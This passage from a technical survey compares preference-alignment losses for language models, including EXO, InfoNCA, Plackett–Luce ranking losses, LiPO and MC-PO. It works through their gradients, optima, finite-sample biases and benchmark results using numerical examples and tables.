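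In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the policy a loss would reach with unlimited data from the errors due to finite samples. Their method differs from EXO in that it imitates stored reference responses with weights exp(r/β)/Z(x). One of the errors follows from the equality for J. If the tilted target assigns total probability s to the stored responses, the best policy confined to those responses falls short of the maximum J by β·log(1/s). With β = 0.1 and s = 1%, the shortfall is 0.46 units of reward, and further training on the same responses cannot remove it. EXO does not confine the policy to its samples, but it too has no direct information about the rewards of other responses.

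### What one training step does

Differentiating the EXO loss gives the coefficient on each response's log-probability:

β_π·p_θ(k)·[log(p_θ(k)/p_r(k)) − KL(p_θ ‖ p_r)].

Qu and colleagues derive the same expression step by step for β_π = 1. Ji and colleagues' printed formula omits β_π, a factor that comes from the chain rule because each score is β_π times a log-ratio. The omission changes the gradient's size but not its direction.

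The logarithm measures how far the policy-implied softmax overshoots the target on response k, and the KL term is the average overshoot under p_θ. Training pushes a response up when its overshoot is below average. The loss therefore initially raises y_2, the second-best response in the four-response example, even though its starting share of 0.25 is slightly above its target of 0.237. Its overshoot is 0.05, while the average is 0.55 because y_3 and y_4 are much further above their targets.

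The table gives the coefficients of both losses with β_π = 1. The last two columns describe a hypothetical later state in which y_1 has 1% of the policy-implied softmax and the other three responses have 33% each. Training raises a response's log-probability when its coefficient is negative.

| Response | Forward KL, start | Reverse KL, start | Forward KL, y_1 at 1% | Reverse KL, y_1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
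| y_1 | −0.394 | −0.375 | −0.634 | −0.054 |
| y_2 | +0.013 | −0.125 | +0.093 | −0.312 |
| y_3 | +0.163 | +0.125 | +0.243 | +0.018 |
| y_4 | +0.218 | +0.375 | +0.298 | +0.348 |

At the start, the two losses push only y_2 in different directions, with the reverse KL raising it along with y_1. Once y_1's softmax probability is close to zero, the forward KL pushes y_1 up about twelve times as hard as the reverse KL, which mostly raises y_2 instead. This is because the factor p_θ(k) shrinks the reverse KL's coefficient for any response with low softmax probability. Training starts from a uniform softmax, so this state could arise only if something else, such as updates on other prompts, had driven y_1 down.

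The losses also respond differently to the reward temperature β_r. If β_r is ten times smaller, the scaled rewards become 20, 10, 0 and −10. The forward coefficients at the start are then −0.75 for y_1 and +0.25 for each of the others, as with a hard label. The reverse coefficients are −3.75, −1.25, +1.25 and +3.75, so they stay evenly spaced, like the rewards. The reverse coefficients can grow without limit, whereas Qu and colleagues prove that forward coefficients never exceed 1 in absolute value (for β_π = 1). EXO's early updates therefore give more weight to prompts whose rewards are widely spread.

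At the start of training, when π_θ equals π_ref, the reverse KL gives each response a coefficient of β_π/K times the difference between its scaled reward and the group mean. Qu and colleagues prove that a step with these coefficients is the ordinary policy-gradient step of reinforcement learning, with the group's average reward as the baseline. A short calculation shows that, averaged over candidate sets drawn from π_ref, this first step points exactly along the gradient of the penalised objective, even with only two responses. It is (K − 1)/K as long as it would be with infinite K. The calculation no longer applies once π_θ has moved away from π_ref.

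### Learning from pairs

Many datasets contain only a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, with no numerical rewards. For these Ji and colleagues set K = 2 and replace the reward-implied softmax with fixed labels, 1 − ε for y_w and ε for y_l. Let p = σ(s_w − s_l) be the policy-implied probability of the preferred response, where each score s is β_π times a log-ratio. The pairwise EXO loss is

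p·log(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/ε).

The smoothing is essential because with ε = 0 the second term divides by zero. The loss is then infinite unless p is exactly 1, which would require an infinite gap between the scores. DPO avoids this problem because in the forward KL the zero label multiplies a finite logarithm instead of appearing inside one. Ji and colleagues set ε to 0.001 throughout. Hugging Face's open-source TRL library includes pairwise EXO, and its documentation recommends the same value and requires ε to be greater than zero.

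Smoothing keeps the loss finite, but ε also sets the target gap between the two scores. The loss reaches its minimum when s_w − s_l = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. This target is the same for every pair, however strong the preference. At β_π = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, reaching it requires the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to grow about a million-fold relative to the reference policy. Unlike DPO's loss, the pairwise EXO loss therefore has its minimum at a finite gap, but it barely penalizes the policy for exceeding that gap. With ε = 0.001, the loss is 2.76 at the start of training and zero at the minimum, and it rises to only 0.001 if the gap then grows without limit.

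Theorem 3.2 also assumes infinitely many responses drawn from the reference policy, but a preference dataset has only two per prompt, often written by another model. To reduce the mismatch between that model and the reference policy, Ji and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on demonstrations from the same domain or, if there are none, on the preferred responses.

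## How do Plackett–Luce ranking losses differ from matching rewards?

InfoNCA and EXO need a numerical reward for every response. Human raters often rank responses instead, because a rater who has read the prompt once can rank several responses to it (Liu, Qin et al., 2024, *LiPO*). Ranking losses also use softmaxes over the candidate set, but whether they lead to the same policy as matching rewards depends on where the rankings came from.

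### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best of K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. Each choice follows a softmax over the responses that remain. If τ(k) is the response in place k, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(τ) = Π_k exp(r_τ(k)/β_r) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r_τ(j)/β_r), with k running from 1 to K.

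The last factor is always 1, and with K = 2 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the four-response example, with scaled rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the order y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4 has probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.31. The reverse order has probability 0.0008.

*Beyond Pairwise* takes an equivalent description from economics, based on random noise. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28) to each scaled reward, then sorting the responses from highest to lowest total, produces orders with exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. A lower β_r makes the noise smaller relative to the rewards, so the orders become more predictable.

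Rafailov and colleagues derived a listwise version of DPO from this model, with β_r = 1. The formula for the tilted target gives

exp(r(x,y)) = (π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β · Z(x)^β.

The factor Z(x)^β is the same for every response, so it cancels at every stage of the ranking, however few responses remain, just as it does in InfoNCA's single softmax. Replacing π* with π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

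L_PL = −Σ_k log( exp(s_τ(k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(s_τ(j)) ),

where s_i is β_π·log(π_θ/π_ref) for response i. An untrained policy has four equal scores in the example, so it gives every order a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, and the loss is log 24, or about 3.18. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, so this loss leaves the overall level of the probabilities as free as InfoNCA does.

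### ListMLE and ListNet

The same problem arose earlier in search, where documents must be ordered for a query. The field that studies it is called learning to rank. Liu and colleagues apply its losses to alignment by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as documents and the scaled log-ratios as scores. They show that listwise DPO is the same loss as ListMLE, which Xia and colleagues proposed for search in 2008. ListMLE is the negative log-likelihood of a whole ranking.

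Cao and colleagues had introduced ListNet a year before, in *Learning to Rank*. It uses only the probability that each item comes first, which in the Plackett–Luce model is an ordinary softmax over all the scores. The loss is the cross-entropy

L_ListNet = −Σ_i z_i·log( exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ),

where the z_i are numerical labels, rescaled to sum to one. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, a method for balancing several training objectives, list two common ways of rescaling. A softmax of the labels gives InfoNCA exactly. Dividing the labels by their sum gives a different target, although Liu and colleagues use this version and describe it as equivalent to Chen and colleagues' loss.

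For labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, dividing each label by their sum gives targets of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.007, while a softmax at temperature 1 gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Dividing by the sum is the same as taking a softmax of the labels' logarithms. A perfect fit would therefore multiply the reference probability by a power of the label, z^(1/β_π), whereas the tilted target multiplies it by an exponential of the reward. A response with a label of zero would get no probability, even if its faults were mild.

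ListNet uses the values of the labels, while ListMLE uses only their order. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of three responses, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE treats the two lists identically. It also has to impose an order on tied responses.

### Random rankings lead to the tilted target

Suppose first that the rankings really are random draws from the Plackett–Luce model of the reward. At some stage of a ranking, let S be the set of responses that remain. The next choice follows the reward-implied softmax restricted to S, written p_r^S, and the loss for that choice is the negative logarithm of the policy-implied softmax restricted to S. Its average is a cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of p_r^S plus a forward KL. Adding up the stages gives

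E[L_PL] = H + Σ_S P(S)·KL(p_r^S ‖ p_θ^S),

where P(S) is the probability that S is the remaining set at some stage, and H is the entropy of the rankings, which training does not affect.

The full candidate set occurs with probability 1, and its term is InfoNCA's forward KL. The other terms compare the same two softmaxes on smaller sets. Restricting a softmax to fewer responses only rescales their probabilities, so if the two softmaxes match on the full set, they match on every subset and the sum is zero. So ListMLE has the same optimum as InfoNCA, and a perfect fit on every candidate set gives the tilted target with effective temperature β_π·β_r. For the untrained policy in the example, the sum is 0.97 nats, of which the full set contributes 0.44.

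A numerical reward gives p_r directly, but a ranking is only one random draw. Estimating p_r from rankings therefore takes many of them, just as DPO needs many single votes on pairs. Each ranking does include comparisons among the weaker responses, which a record of only the winner would omit.

The result also depends on the Plackett–Luce model being right, and the model handles near-duplicates poorly. If a rater is indifferent between answers A and B, and a paraphrase of A is added to the set, the rater would probably still rank B first about half the time. These first choices imply that B has twice the weight of A, but without the paraphrase, the choices between A and B imply equal weights. No set of rewards fits both, so minimizing the loss produces a compromise. Paraphrases can easily occur among several responses sampled from one language model.

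### Sorted rankings have no finite optimum

Most rankings in this literature are not random. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) collected five responses per prompt from five models, scored them with a reward model and sorted them. They kept only rankings in which neighboring scores were far enough apart. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the same Plackett–Luce loss to generated chains of video captions.

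Sorting by score is the Gumbel procedure without the noise. This corresponds to a reward temperature of zero, so the effective temperature is also zero. The table shows the effect in the four-response example when the policy's scores are equally spaced and in the right order.

| Gap between neighboring scores | Probability of the sorted order | Loss on the sorted order | Average loss on random rankings |
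|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 31% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.02 | 5.8 |

With random rankings, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, which matches the gap between the scaled rewards. Larger gaps make the policy overconfident, so the loss rises sharply when a lower-reward response is occasionally ranked above a higher-reward one. This never happens with sorted rankings, so widening the gaps always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. At β_π = 0.1, a gap of 5 changes the odds between neighboring responses by a factor of e^50. In practice, the learning rate, the length of training and the parameters shared between prompts determine the final policy.

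So ListMLE on sorted scores is not probability matching. The reward model's numbers affect only the order, and a lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a lead of 2. Haldar and colleagues' filter removes the closest calls, where the order is most likely to be wrong, but the lists that survive it still contain no information about distances. (Robust forms of listwise training also exist, such as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).)

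The first training step also differs from InfoNCA's. For the sorted order, the slopes of the loss with respect to the four scores start at −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08, so training raises y_2 from the first step, whereas InfoNCA does not. Training pushes hardest on the worst response, lowering its score, because that response is a losing candidate at every stage. With eight responses, the slope for the last place starts at 1.72, while the slope for the first place never exceeds 1 in size. If the worst response resembles the better ones, this push could lower their scores too.

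Score margins can stay finite even when the data are sorted. Haldar and colleagues' own method, f-RPO, scores each response by itself instead of comparing it with the others in its set. In one version, for pairs, the loss is exp(−s_w) + s_l. A response that is better than a fraction F of the responses it might meet wins its pair with probability F and loses with probability 1 − F, so its average loss is lowest when exp(s) = F/(1 − F). For a response at the 90th percentile, that is a score of log 9, or about 2.2. The random choice of opponents keeps this score finite, as noisy judgments would. It doesn't have this effect in ListMLE, because that loss depends only on differences between scores, and the better response of any two always wins.

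Their theorem extends this to longer rankings and other divergences, and guarantees that the optimal scores never reverse the true order of quality. These scores depend on each response's percentile, so the size of the rewards still does not affect them. As with NCA, the scores cannot all reach their ideal values because the policy's probabilities must sum to one.

### Label values as weights

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, brings the label values back in a different way. It sums a DPO-style loss over all pairs in the list, with a weight on each pair:

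Σ_{z_i > z_j} Δ_ij·log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), where Δ_ij = |2^z_i − 2^z_j|·|1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|.

The z_i are the original labels between 0 and 1, and the ranks come from the policy's current scores. The weight Δ_ij is how much discounted cumulative gain, a standard search metric, would change if the two responses swapped places. The label part of the weight between the best and worst responses is about 50 times larger in the first of Liu and colleagues' two lists than in the second. The rank part makes a swap between first and second place count about five times as much as a swap between third and fourth.

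LiPO-λ's weights determine how strongly training pushes two scores apart, but not how large the gap should be. Every pair with different labels still has a positive weight and a hard label, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as in DPO. LiPO-λ uses more of the reward than ListMLE does, but it doesn't match any distribution implied by the reward. It did better than listwise DPO in Liu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that good weighting can matter even when the loss has no finite optimum.

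Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) go further in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* and train directly on a smooth approximation to a normalised form of the same metric. The exact metric reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the order is right, regardless of the gaps between scores. Many policies produce that order, so the smoothing and the training procedure determine which one is learned.

### One winner and several losers

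If the Plackett–Luce model stops after its first choice, the loss is −log p_θ(w) for the winner w, which is the hard-label limit of InfoNCA. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) distinguishes the two models by what a rater reports, which is a whole permutation in the full model and only the preferred item in the one-choice model. The one-choice loss discards the order of the losers as well as the sizes of all the reward gaps.

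Discarding the order of the losing responses may do little harm. *Beyond Pairwise* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on five responses per prompt, sorted by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 48.1% of the time when trained on winners alone and 47.7% when trained on the top two places, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. A variant that replaces Plackett–Luce with a model based purely on rank positions scored 51.2% with one place, 53.0% with two and 51.1% with four. The paper suggests that lower places are harder to judge and so add noise.

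Haldar and colleagues found a small benefit from training on full rankings instead of pairs. They measured the correlation between the model's ordering of fixed responses and the reward model's ordering. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 after DPO on pairs, and 0.113 after listwise DPO with the same number of steps.

The choice of losers also matters. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-winner loss to models that describe images. For a fixed text, the candidates are one image that fits it and three that do not. The gradient weights each wrong image by its softmax share among the wrong images, so those the model scores as most compatible with the text count most.

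Li and colleagues cannot use every possible wrong image, so they select a few and divide each weight by q, the probability of sampling that image. This importance sampling corrects the gradient only if q is the actual selection probability. Their algorithm makes the final selection greedily, based on how informative and varied the images are, so the correction is at best approximate.

Using images as candidates also breaks the derivation of the loss. The image is part of the prompt, so each candidate has its own partition function, and these do not cancel. The loss may still train a model to attend to images, but its optimum is no longer the tilted target.

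### Several winners with no order among them

Recommendation data often consist of a set of items a user liked and a set the user did not choose. Every liked item should rank above every unchosen item, but the data contain no order within either set. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact Plackett–Luce probability of such an outcome is a sum over all k! possible orders of the k liked items. A shorter formula still has 2^k terms.

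Their substitute is to draw k items independently from the softmax over the whole candidate set and compute the probability that each liked item comes up exactly once:

k!·Π_{i liked} p_θ(i).

The substitute is never larger than the exact probability. The Plackett–Luce model removes each item after choosing it, which raises the chances of the rest, while independent draws can pick the same item twice. The negative logarithm of the substitute is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss. If y_1 and y_2 are the liked items in the four-response example and the policy matches the rewards, the exact probability is 0.63 and the substitute is 2 × 0.644 × 0.237 = 0.31. The two are equal when there is only one liked item.

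Apart from a constant, the Mult-DPO loss is k times ListNet's cross-entropy with a label of 1/k for each liked item and zero for the others, so it is a form of softmax matching with very coarse labels. As a side effect, the equal labels pull the liked items towards equal scores. The exact loss has no such pull once the other items' share is negligible, because it approaches zero whatever the balance among the liked items.

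For data with ratings, Zhu and colleagues group the items by rating and apply the loss to each group in turn, from the top down, comparing it with everything below it. With one item in each group, this is ListMLE. Groups allow ties, which a strict ranking does not, but the loss still doesn't account for the distances between ratings. Three films with ratings of 5, 4 and 1 produce the same loss as three with ratings of 5, 2 and 1.

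## Does a small number of responses bias the result?

A loss that sums over only four or eight sampled responses, as is common, need not miss the tilted target. Training can reach the target if the loss normalises both the rewards and the policy's scores over the same responses and the model can represent the target. When both conditions hold, a small set is enough even though a usable estimate of the partition function, which sums over all possible text, can take about 10^40 responses. If either condition fails, the number of responses, K, affects the policy that training reaches.

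### Two responses are enough for a realizable target

If the tilted target is realizable, some parameters make every score s(y) = β_π·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equal to r(x,y)/β_r plus a constant. Then p_θ equals p_r on every candidate set, so the KL divergence is zero on each one and these parameters minimize its average.

It remains to show that no other policy does equally well. The average divergence is a weighted sum of terms that are never negative, so it is zero only if p_θ = p_r on every candidate set that can occur. Choose any two responses, y and y'. If K is at least 2 and the sampling distribution gives every response some probability, some candidate sets contain both. On such a set,

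exp(s(y) − s(y')) = p_θ(y)/p_θ(y') = p_r(y)/p_r(y') = exp((r(x,y) − r(x,y'))/β_r).

Each response's score therefore differs from its scaled reward by the same constant, so the policy is the tilted target with effective temperature β_π·β_r.

The proof works for either direction of the KL divergence and for any K of 2 or more. It also works for any full-support sampling distribution, because that distribution only determines each candidate set's weight in the average.

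This result corresponds to Ma and Collins' result on multi-way noise contrastive estimation, but uses rewards instead of real data points. They contrast their method with an older one that uses importance sampling to approximate the gradient of the log-likelihood. The two losses look similar, but the bias in the older method's gradient disappears only as K goes to infinity.

A small K does make the estimate less precise. Once K is large enough, the estimator's mean squared error is within C/√K of the best achievable, for some constant C. In Ma and Collins' simulations, the choice of K mattered less as the dataset grew, and a very small K seemed to suffice for large datasets.

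In alignment, the assumption that is hard to meet is that the probabilities match on *every* candidate set. UltraFeedback, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used for InfoNCA, has about 64,000 instructions, each with one set of four responses. Fitting one set perfectly fixes three differences between scores. The probabilities of all other responses to that prompt depend on how the network generalises.

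### Normalising only the rewards

A simpler method fine-tunes the policy on the K responses, using the reward-implied softmax as weights:

L = −Σ_i p_r(i)·log π_θ(y_i|x).

Jiao and colleagues propose a version of this reward-weighted fine-tuning with weights exp(r/β)/Z(x). With the true Z(x), its optimum is the tilted target. Dividing by the sum of exp(r/β) over the candidate set avoids computing Z(x), but it normalises only the rewards, because log π_θ(y_i|x) is not part of a softmax over the set.

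Averaged over candidate sets, this loss is a cross-entropy whose optimum is the distribution q_K, obtained by drawing K responses from π_ref and picking one with probability p_r(i). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same procedure as a way to choose answers without any training. Write w(y) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), which averages 1 over responses from π_ref. The paper's formula is then

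q_K(y) = π_ref(y|x)·E[ K·w(y) / (w(y) + w(y_2) + … + w(y_K)) ],

with y_2, …, y_K drawn from π_ref. The fraction is always below K when K is at least 2, so no response can gain more than K-fold over its reference probability. The procedure can only pick a response that is in the set, and a response with probability p is in at most a fraction Kp of the sets.

Suppose a prompt has one rare, excellent response with a reference probability of 0.01 and an exp(r/β) of 100, while every other response has an exp(r/β) of 1. Then Z(x) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 = 1.99, and the tilted target gives the rare response a probability of 1/1.99, or about 0.50. With K = 4, exactly one copy appears in 3.88% of candidate sets, where its weight is 100/103, or 0.97. Sets with several copies add another 0.0006 to the response's expected weight, so weighted fine-tuning gives it a probability of about 0.038 instead of 0.50.

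| K | Candidate sets containing the rare response | Probability learned by weighted fine-tuning | Optimum of two-sided matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Two-sided matching, as in InfoNCA and EXO, has the correct optimum at every K, so a small K does not bias the result. Whenever the rare response appears alongside an ordinary one, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by log 100, as they do under the target. The sets without the rare response have equal rewards and give no information about it. A small K does make the evidence scarce. At K = 4, a dataset with one candidate set for each of 1,000 similar prompts would contain the rare kind of response in only about 39 sets.

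Weighted fine-tuning does have the advantage of always raising the candidates' probabilities, so it avoids the problem of preferred responses becoming less likely.

### How fast the one-sided error shrinks

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π* ‖ q_K) ≤ log(1 + CV²/K),

where CV², the squared coefficient of variation, is the variance of w(y) under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is also at most sinh²(1/(2β))/K, which is about 5,500/K at β = 0.1. With four responses, the paper's guarantee of a divergence no greater than 0.1 requires a temperature of at least 1.05. At that temperature the best possible reward multiplies a response's odds against the worst by only 2.6.

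A separate theorem bounds the relative shortfall in expected reward by M/(M + K), where no w(y) exceeds M + 1. This bound can be very close to the actual shortfall. If the rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, then M is 49.3, and at K = 4 the bound is 92.5% and the actual shortfall is 92.4%.

The paper also states that the divergence cannot shrink faster than 1/K, and it supports this with an example that has two outcomes. The rare-response problem has the same form and contradicts the claim. At K = 1,000 the paper's formula gives a divergence of 0.0245, but direct calculation gives about 0.0003. At K = 2,000 the calculated value is about 0.00008, so doubling K cuts it roughly fourfold. Expanding the formula for q_K shows why:

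q_K(y) ≈ π*(y|x)·[1 + (E[w²] − w(y))/K].

The error in each probability shrinks like 1/K. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of the error, so the divergence shrinks like 1/K² when the weights are bounded. The upper bound is still valid but loose for large K.

### The weight that InfoNCA leaves out

InfoNCA normalises both sides, but its practical loss differs from the one that its derivation produces. The derived loss gives each term the weight exp(r_i/β_r)/(K·Z(x)). Let Ẑ be the average of exp(r_j/β_r) over the candidate set. Then

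exp(r_i/β_r)/(K·Z) = (Ẑ/Z)·exp(r_i/β_r)/(K·Ẑ) = (Ẑ/Z)·p_r(i),

and the derived loss is the average of (Ẑ/Z)·L_InfoNCA. When Chen and colleagues replace Z with Ẑ, they remove this factor, which gives more weight to candidate sets with high rewards.

Removing the weight Ẑ/Z does not change the optimum for a realizable target, since p_θ = p_r minimises the loss on every set regardless of the weights. Removing it can still have a large effect on training. In the rare-response example at K = 4, the weight is 0.50 for a set without the rare response and 12.9 for a set with one copy. Sets that contain the rare response are 3.9% of all sets but account for 52% of the total weight in the derived loss. Before training, the average forward KL on the candidate set is 0.62 nats with the weights and 0.05 nats without them.

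Chen and colleagues say that K determines how accurately the candidate set estimates Z(x). Algebraically, an inaccurate estimate Ẑ changes only how much a set counts, not what fits it best. Keeping the exact weight would require knowing Z(x), and when rewards vary sharply, a few candidate sets would dominate the gradient. The practical loss is more stable but puts less emphasis on rare successes.

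EXO leaves out a weight and also a second term. With ρ(y) = π̃_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as before, where π̃_θ is the blend of the two policies, let ρ̂ and ŵ be the averages of ρ and w over the candidate set, with w at temperature β_r. The sample average for the reverse KL over all responses then splits into

(1/K)·Σ_i ρ(y_i)·log(ρ(y_i)/w(y_i)) = ρ̂·[KL(p_θ ‖ p_r) + log(ρ̂/ŵ)].

EXO keeps only the KL term inside the brackets. It omits the logarithm, which depends on the overall level of the K probabilities, so the EXO loss can be zero even after all of them have fallen. The weight and the logarithm both disappear as K goes to infinity, which is the limit in Ji and colleagues' theorem.

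### Two biases that cancel

Finite K also biases the gradient before training reaches the optimum. Let g_i be the gradient of log π_θ(y_i|x). The gradient of the InfoNCA loss is

β_π·[Σ_i p_θ(i)·g_i − Σ_i p_r(i)·g_i].

Both sums are self-normalised estimates. The sum with p_r estimates μ_r, the average of g under the reference policy tilted at temperature β_r. Its bias is, to leading order,

E[Σ_i p_r(i)·g_i] − μ_r ≈ −(1/K)·E[w(y)²·(g(y) − μ_r)],

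with y drawn from π_ref. The bias arises because a response with a large weight also enlarges the total by which the estimate divides it, so such responses count for too little. The sum with p_θ estimates μ_θ, the average of g under the blend, and its bias has the same form with ρ in place of w and μ_θ in place of μ_r.

When p_θ = p_r, the two sums are identical, so the biases and the sampling noise cancel and the gradient is exactly zero on every candidate set. Before that point, the biases generally differ, so the average training step points in a slightly different direction than it would with an infinite K.

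This also explains the error in weighted fine-tuning, whose gradient contains only the sum with p_r. With finite K, the omitted sum has a bias that would have cancelled the bias in the sum with p_r. Over all responses, the omission would make no difference, because the omitted sum would be the average of ∇log π_θ under the policy, which is zero since probabilities always sum to one.

Restoring the factor Ẑ/Z makes the estimate of μ_r unbiased at any K, since (Ẑ/Z)·p_r(i) is w(y_i)/K. In their work on contrastive divergence, Chen, Liu and colleagues prove a related result for the policy. Their estimate of the normaliser's gradient is unbiased if one response is drawn from the distribution implied by the policy's scores and the rest from the proposal distribution. Their online method approximates this condition by taking the preferred response from the current policy, but it selects the best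 of several samples, and the theorem requires a random draw.

### When the model cannot fit the target

If no parameters make p_θ equal to p_r everywhere, the biases may not cancel, and the solution depends on K. For example, an artificial model could have a single parameter, the factor by which training multiplies the odds of one marked response. The model must use the same factor for two prompts, with β_π = 1. For prompt A, the marked response is the rare one from the earlier example, and the right factor is 100. For prompt B, the marked response has a reference probability of 0.5 and the same reward as all others, so the right factor is 1.

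| Loss, averaged over the two prompts | Factor at the optimum |
|---|---|
| InfoNCA, K = 2 | 1.08 |
| InfoNCA, K = 4 | 1.16 |
| InfoNCA with the weight Ẑ/Z restored, K = 4 | 3.5 |
| Forward KL over all responses (infinite K) | 10.1 |

With K = 4, only 3.9% of prompt A's candidate sets contain the marked response together with others, compared with 87.5% of prompt B's, so the compromise favours prompt B. A small K shifts a misspecified model towards frequent comparisons at the expense of rare, high-reward responses. The missing weight accounts for only part of this shift.

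Real language models are far more flexible than this one, but they may not be able to represent every tilted target. Ji and colleagues cite a proof from complexity theory that models which generate one token at a time cannot capture all distributions of this form. A reward model scores a finished answer, but the policy has to assign probabilities to the opening words before it has generated the rest. Training also usually stops before the fit is perfect. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its size in a real model has to be measured.

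### How many responses carry the information

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as K samples with unequal weights. The usual large-K formula is K/(1 + CV²), with the same CV² as in the bound for soft best-of-n sampling. For a single candidate set, the standard estimate is 1/Σ_i p_r(i)², which is about 2.1 in the earlier four-response example with probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

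For rewards with a standard normal distribution, 1 + CV² equals exp(1/β_r²). At a temperature of β_r = 1, eight responses therefore have an effective sample size of about three. At β_r = 0.5 the formula gives 0.15, which indicates that the large-K approximation has failed, because one response often takes most of the weight in a set. The loss then behaves much as it would with a hard label. Increasing K still helps by supplying a better top response and more alternatives to compare it with, but the label remains sharp.

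The relevant temperature is β_r, not the effective temperature β_π·β_r. Setting β_r = 1 and β_π = 0.1 gives an effective temperature of 0.1 while keeping the labels soft. Two-sided matching still has the sharp target as its optimum if that target is realizable. However, these settings amplify errors. An error of 0.1 in a score difference becomes an error of 1 in the difference between log-ratios, which changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of e.

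### Responses from other models

The four responses to each UltraFeedback instruction come from various language models, not from the reference policy. The optimum of two-sided matching is still π_ref·exp(r/β), up to normalisation, because the reward-implied softmax does not depend on the distribution that supplied the responses. Selecting responses by reward doesn't move this optimum either, provided every response remains connected to the others through shared candidate sets. Ji and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which also changes the frequencies of responses without excluding any. Sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens do exclude some responses, and the loss then does not directly constrain them.

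Weighted fine-tuning is much more sensitive to the source of the responses. As K grows, it learns μ·exp(r/β), which does not depend on the reference policy, so the trained model imitates the other models' better answers. That may be useful, but it is a different aim from improving the reference policy while staying close to it.

Another problem arises if the label itself depends on the source, for example if a strong model wrote every preferred response and a weaker one every rejected response. Suppose the preferred response is a draw from π* and the rejected ones are draws from μ. In the formulation of Chen, Liu and colleagues, the distribution fitted to π* is then μ·(π_θ/π_ref)^β_π, so the optimum is

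π_θ ∝ π_ref·(π*/μ)^(1/β_π).

With β_π = 1 and μ = π_ref, this is π*. If μ gives a response ten times the probability that π_ref does, that response's odds are ten times too low. With β_π = 0.1, the same mismatch adds a factor of 10^10. Labels that depend only on the responses in the set, such as softmaxes of rewards, do not have this problem.

For a misspecified model, μ matters even with reward labels, because it determines which comparisons most influence the fit. Adding log(π_ref/μ) to the scores in both softmaxes can correct for this, since the sums then estimate the same quantities as they would with samples from π_ref. This correction requires the responses' probabilities under μ, which published datasets may not include. It also makes the weights more variable, which may reduce the effective sample size. Fine-tuning the reference policy on similar responses, as Ji and colleagues do,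 brings π_ref closer to μ without those probabilities, but it also changes the tilted target, which depends on π_ref.

### Choosing harder rejected responses

When K is small, the choice of responses can matter as much as their number. MC-PO, the method of Chen, Liu and colleagues, starts from one preferred response and several others. At each step it computes the policy-implied softmax over these candidates, samples one from it and uses that as the rejected response in the DPO loss. This favours responses whose probability has risen most relative to the reference policy. MC-PO therefore trains less often on pairs whose gap is already wide, where DPO's gradient is close to zero. The extra calculations add about 30% to training time.

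Chen, Liu and colleagues tested it on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt from different models. They used the top answer as the preferred response, discarded the second and drew the rejected response from the other five. A judge model compared the answers of the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GPT-4's, and the table shows the average win rates over three training runs.

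| Rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random (DPO) | 33.7% | 60.3% |
| One, chosen by MC-PO | 35.8% | 63.8% |
| Three, chosen at random | 34.4% | 61.2% |
| Three, chosen by MC-PO | 37.4% | 66.2% |

DPO with one random response had standard deviations of 2.5 and 2.1 points, so the gains in that comparison are modest, but the advantage is clearer with three responses. With all five candidates available, always taking the highest-scoring one worked about as well as MC-PO. Taking the lowest-scoring one gave poor and variable results.

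The source of the candidates also mattered. When all of them came from the instruction-tuned Llama model itself, MC-PO led the best competing method by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this mixed result to the candidates' lack of variety.

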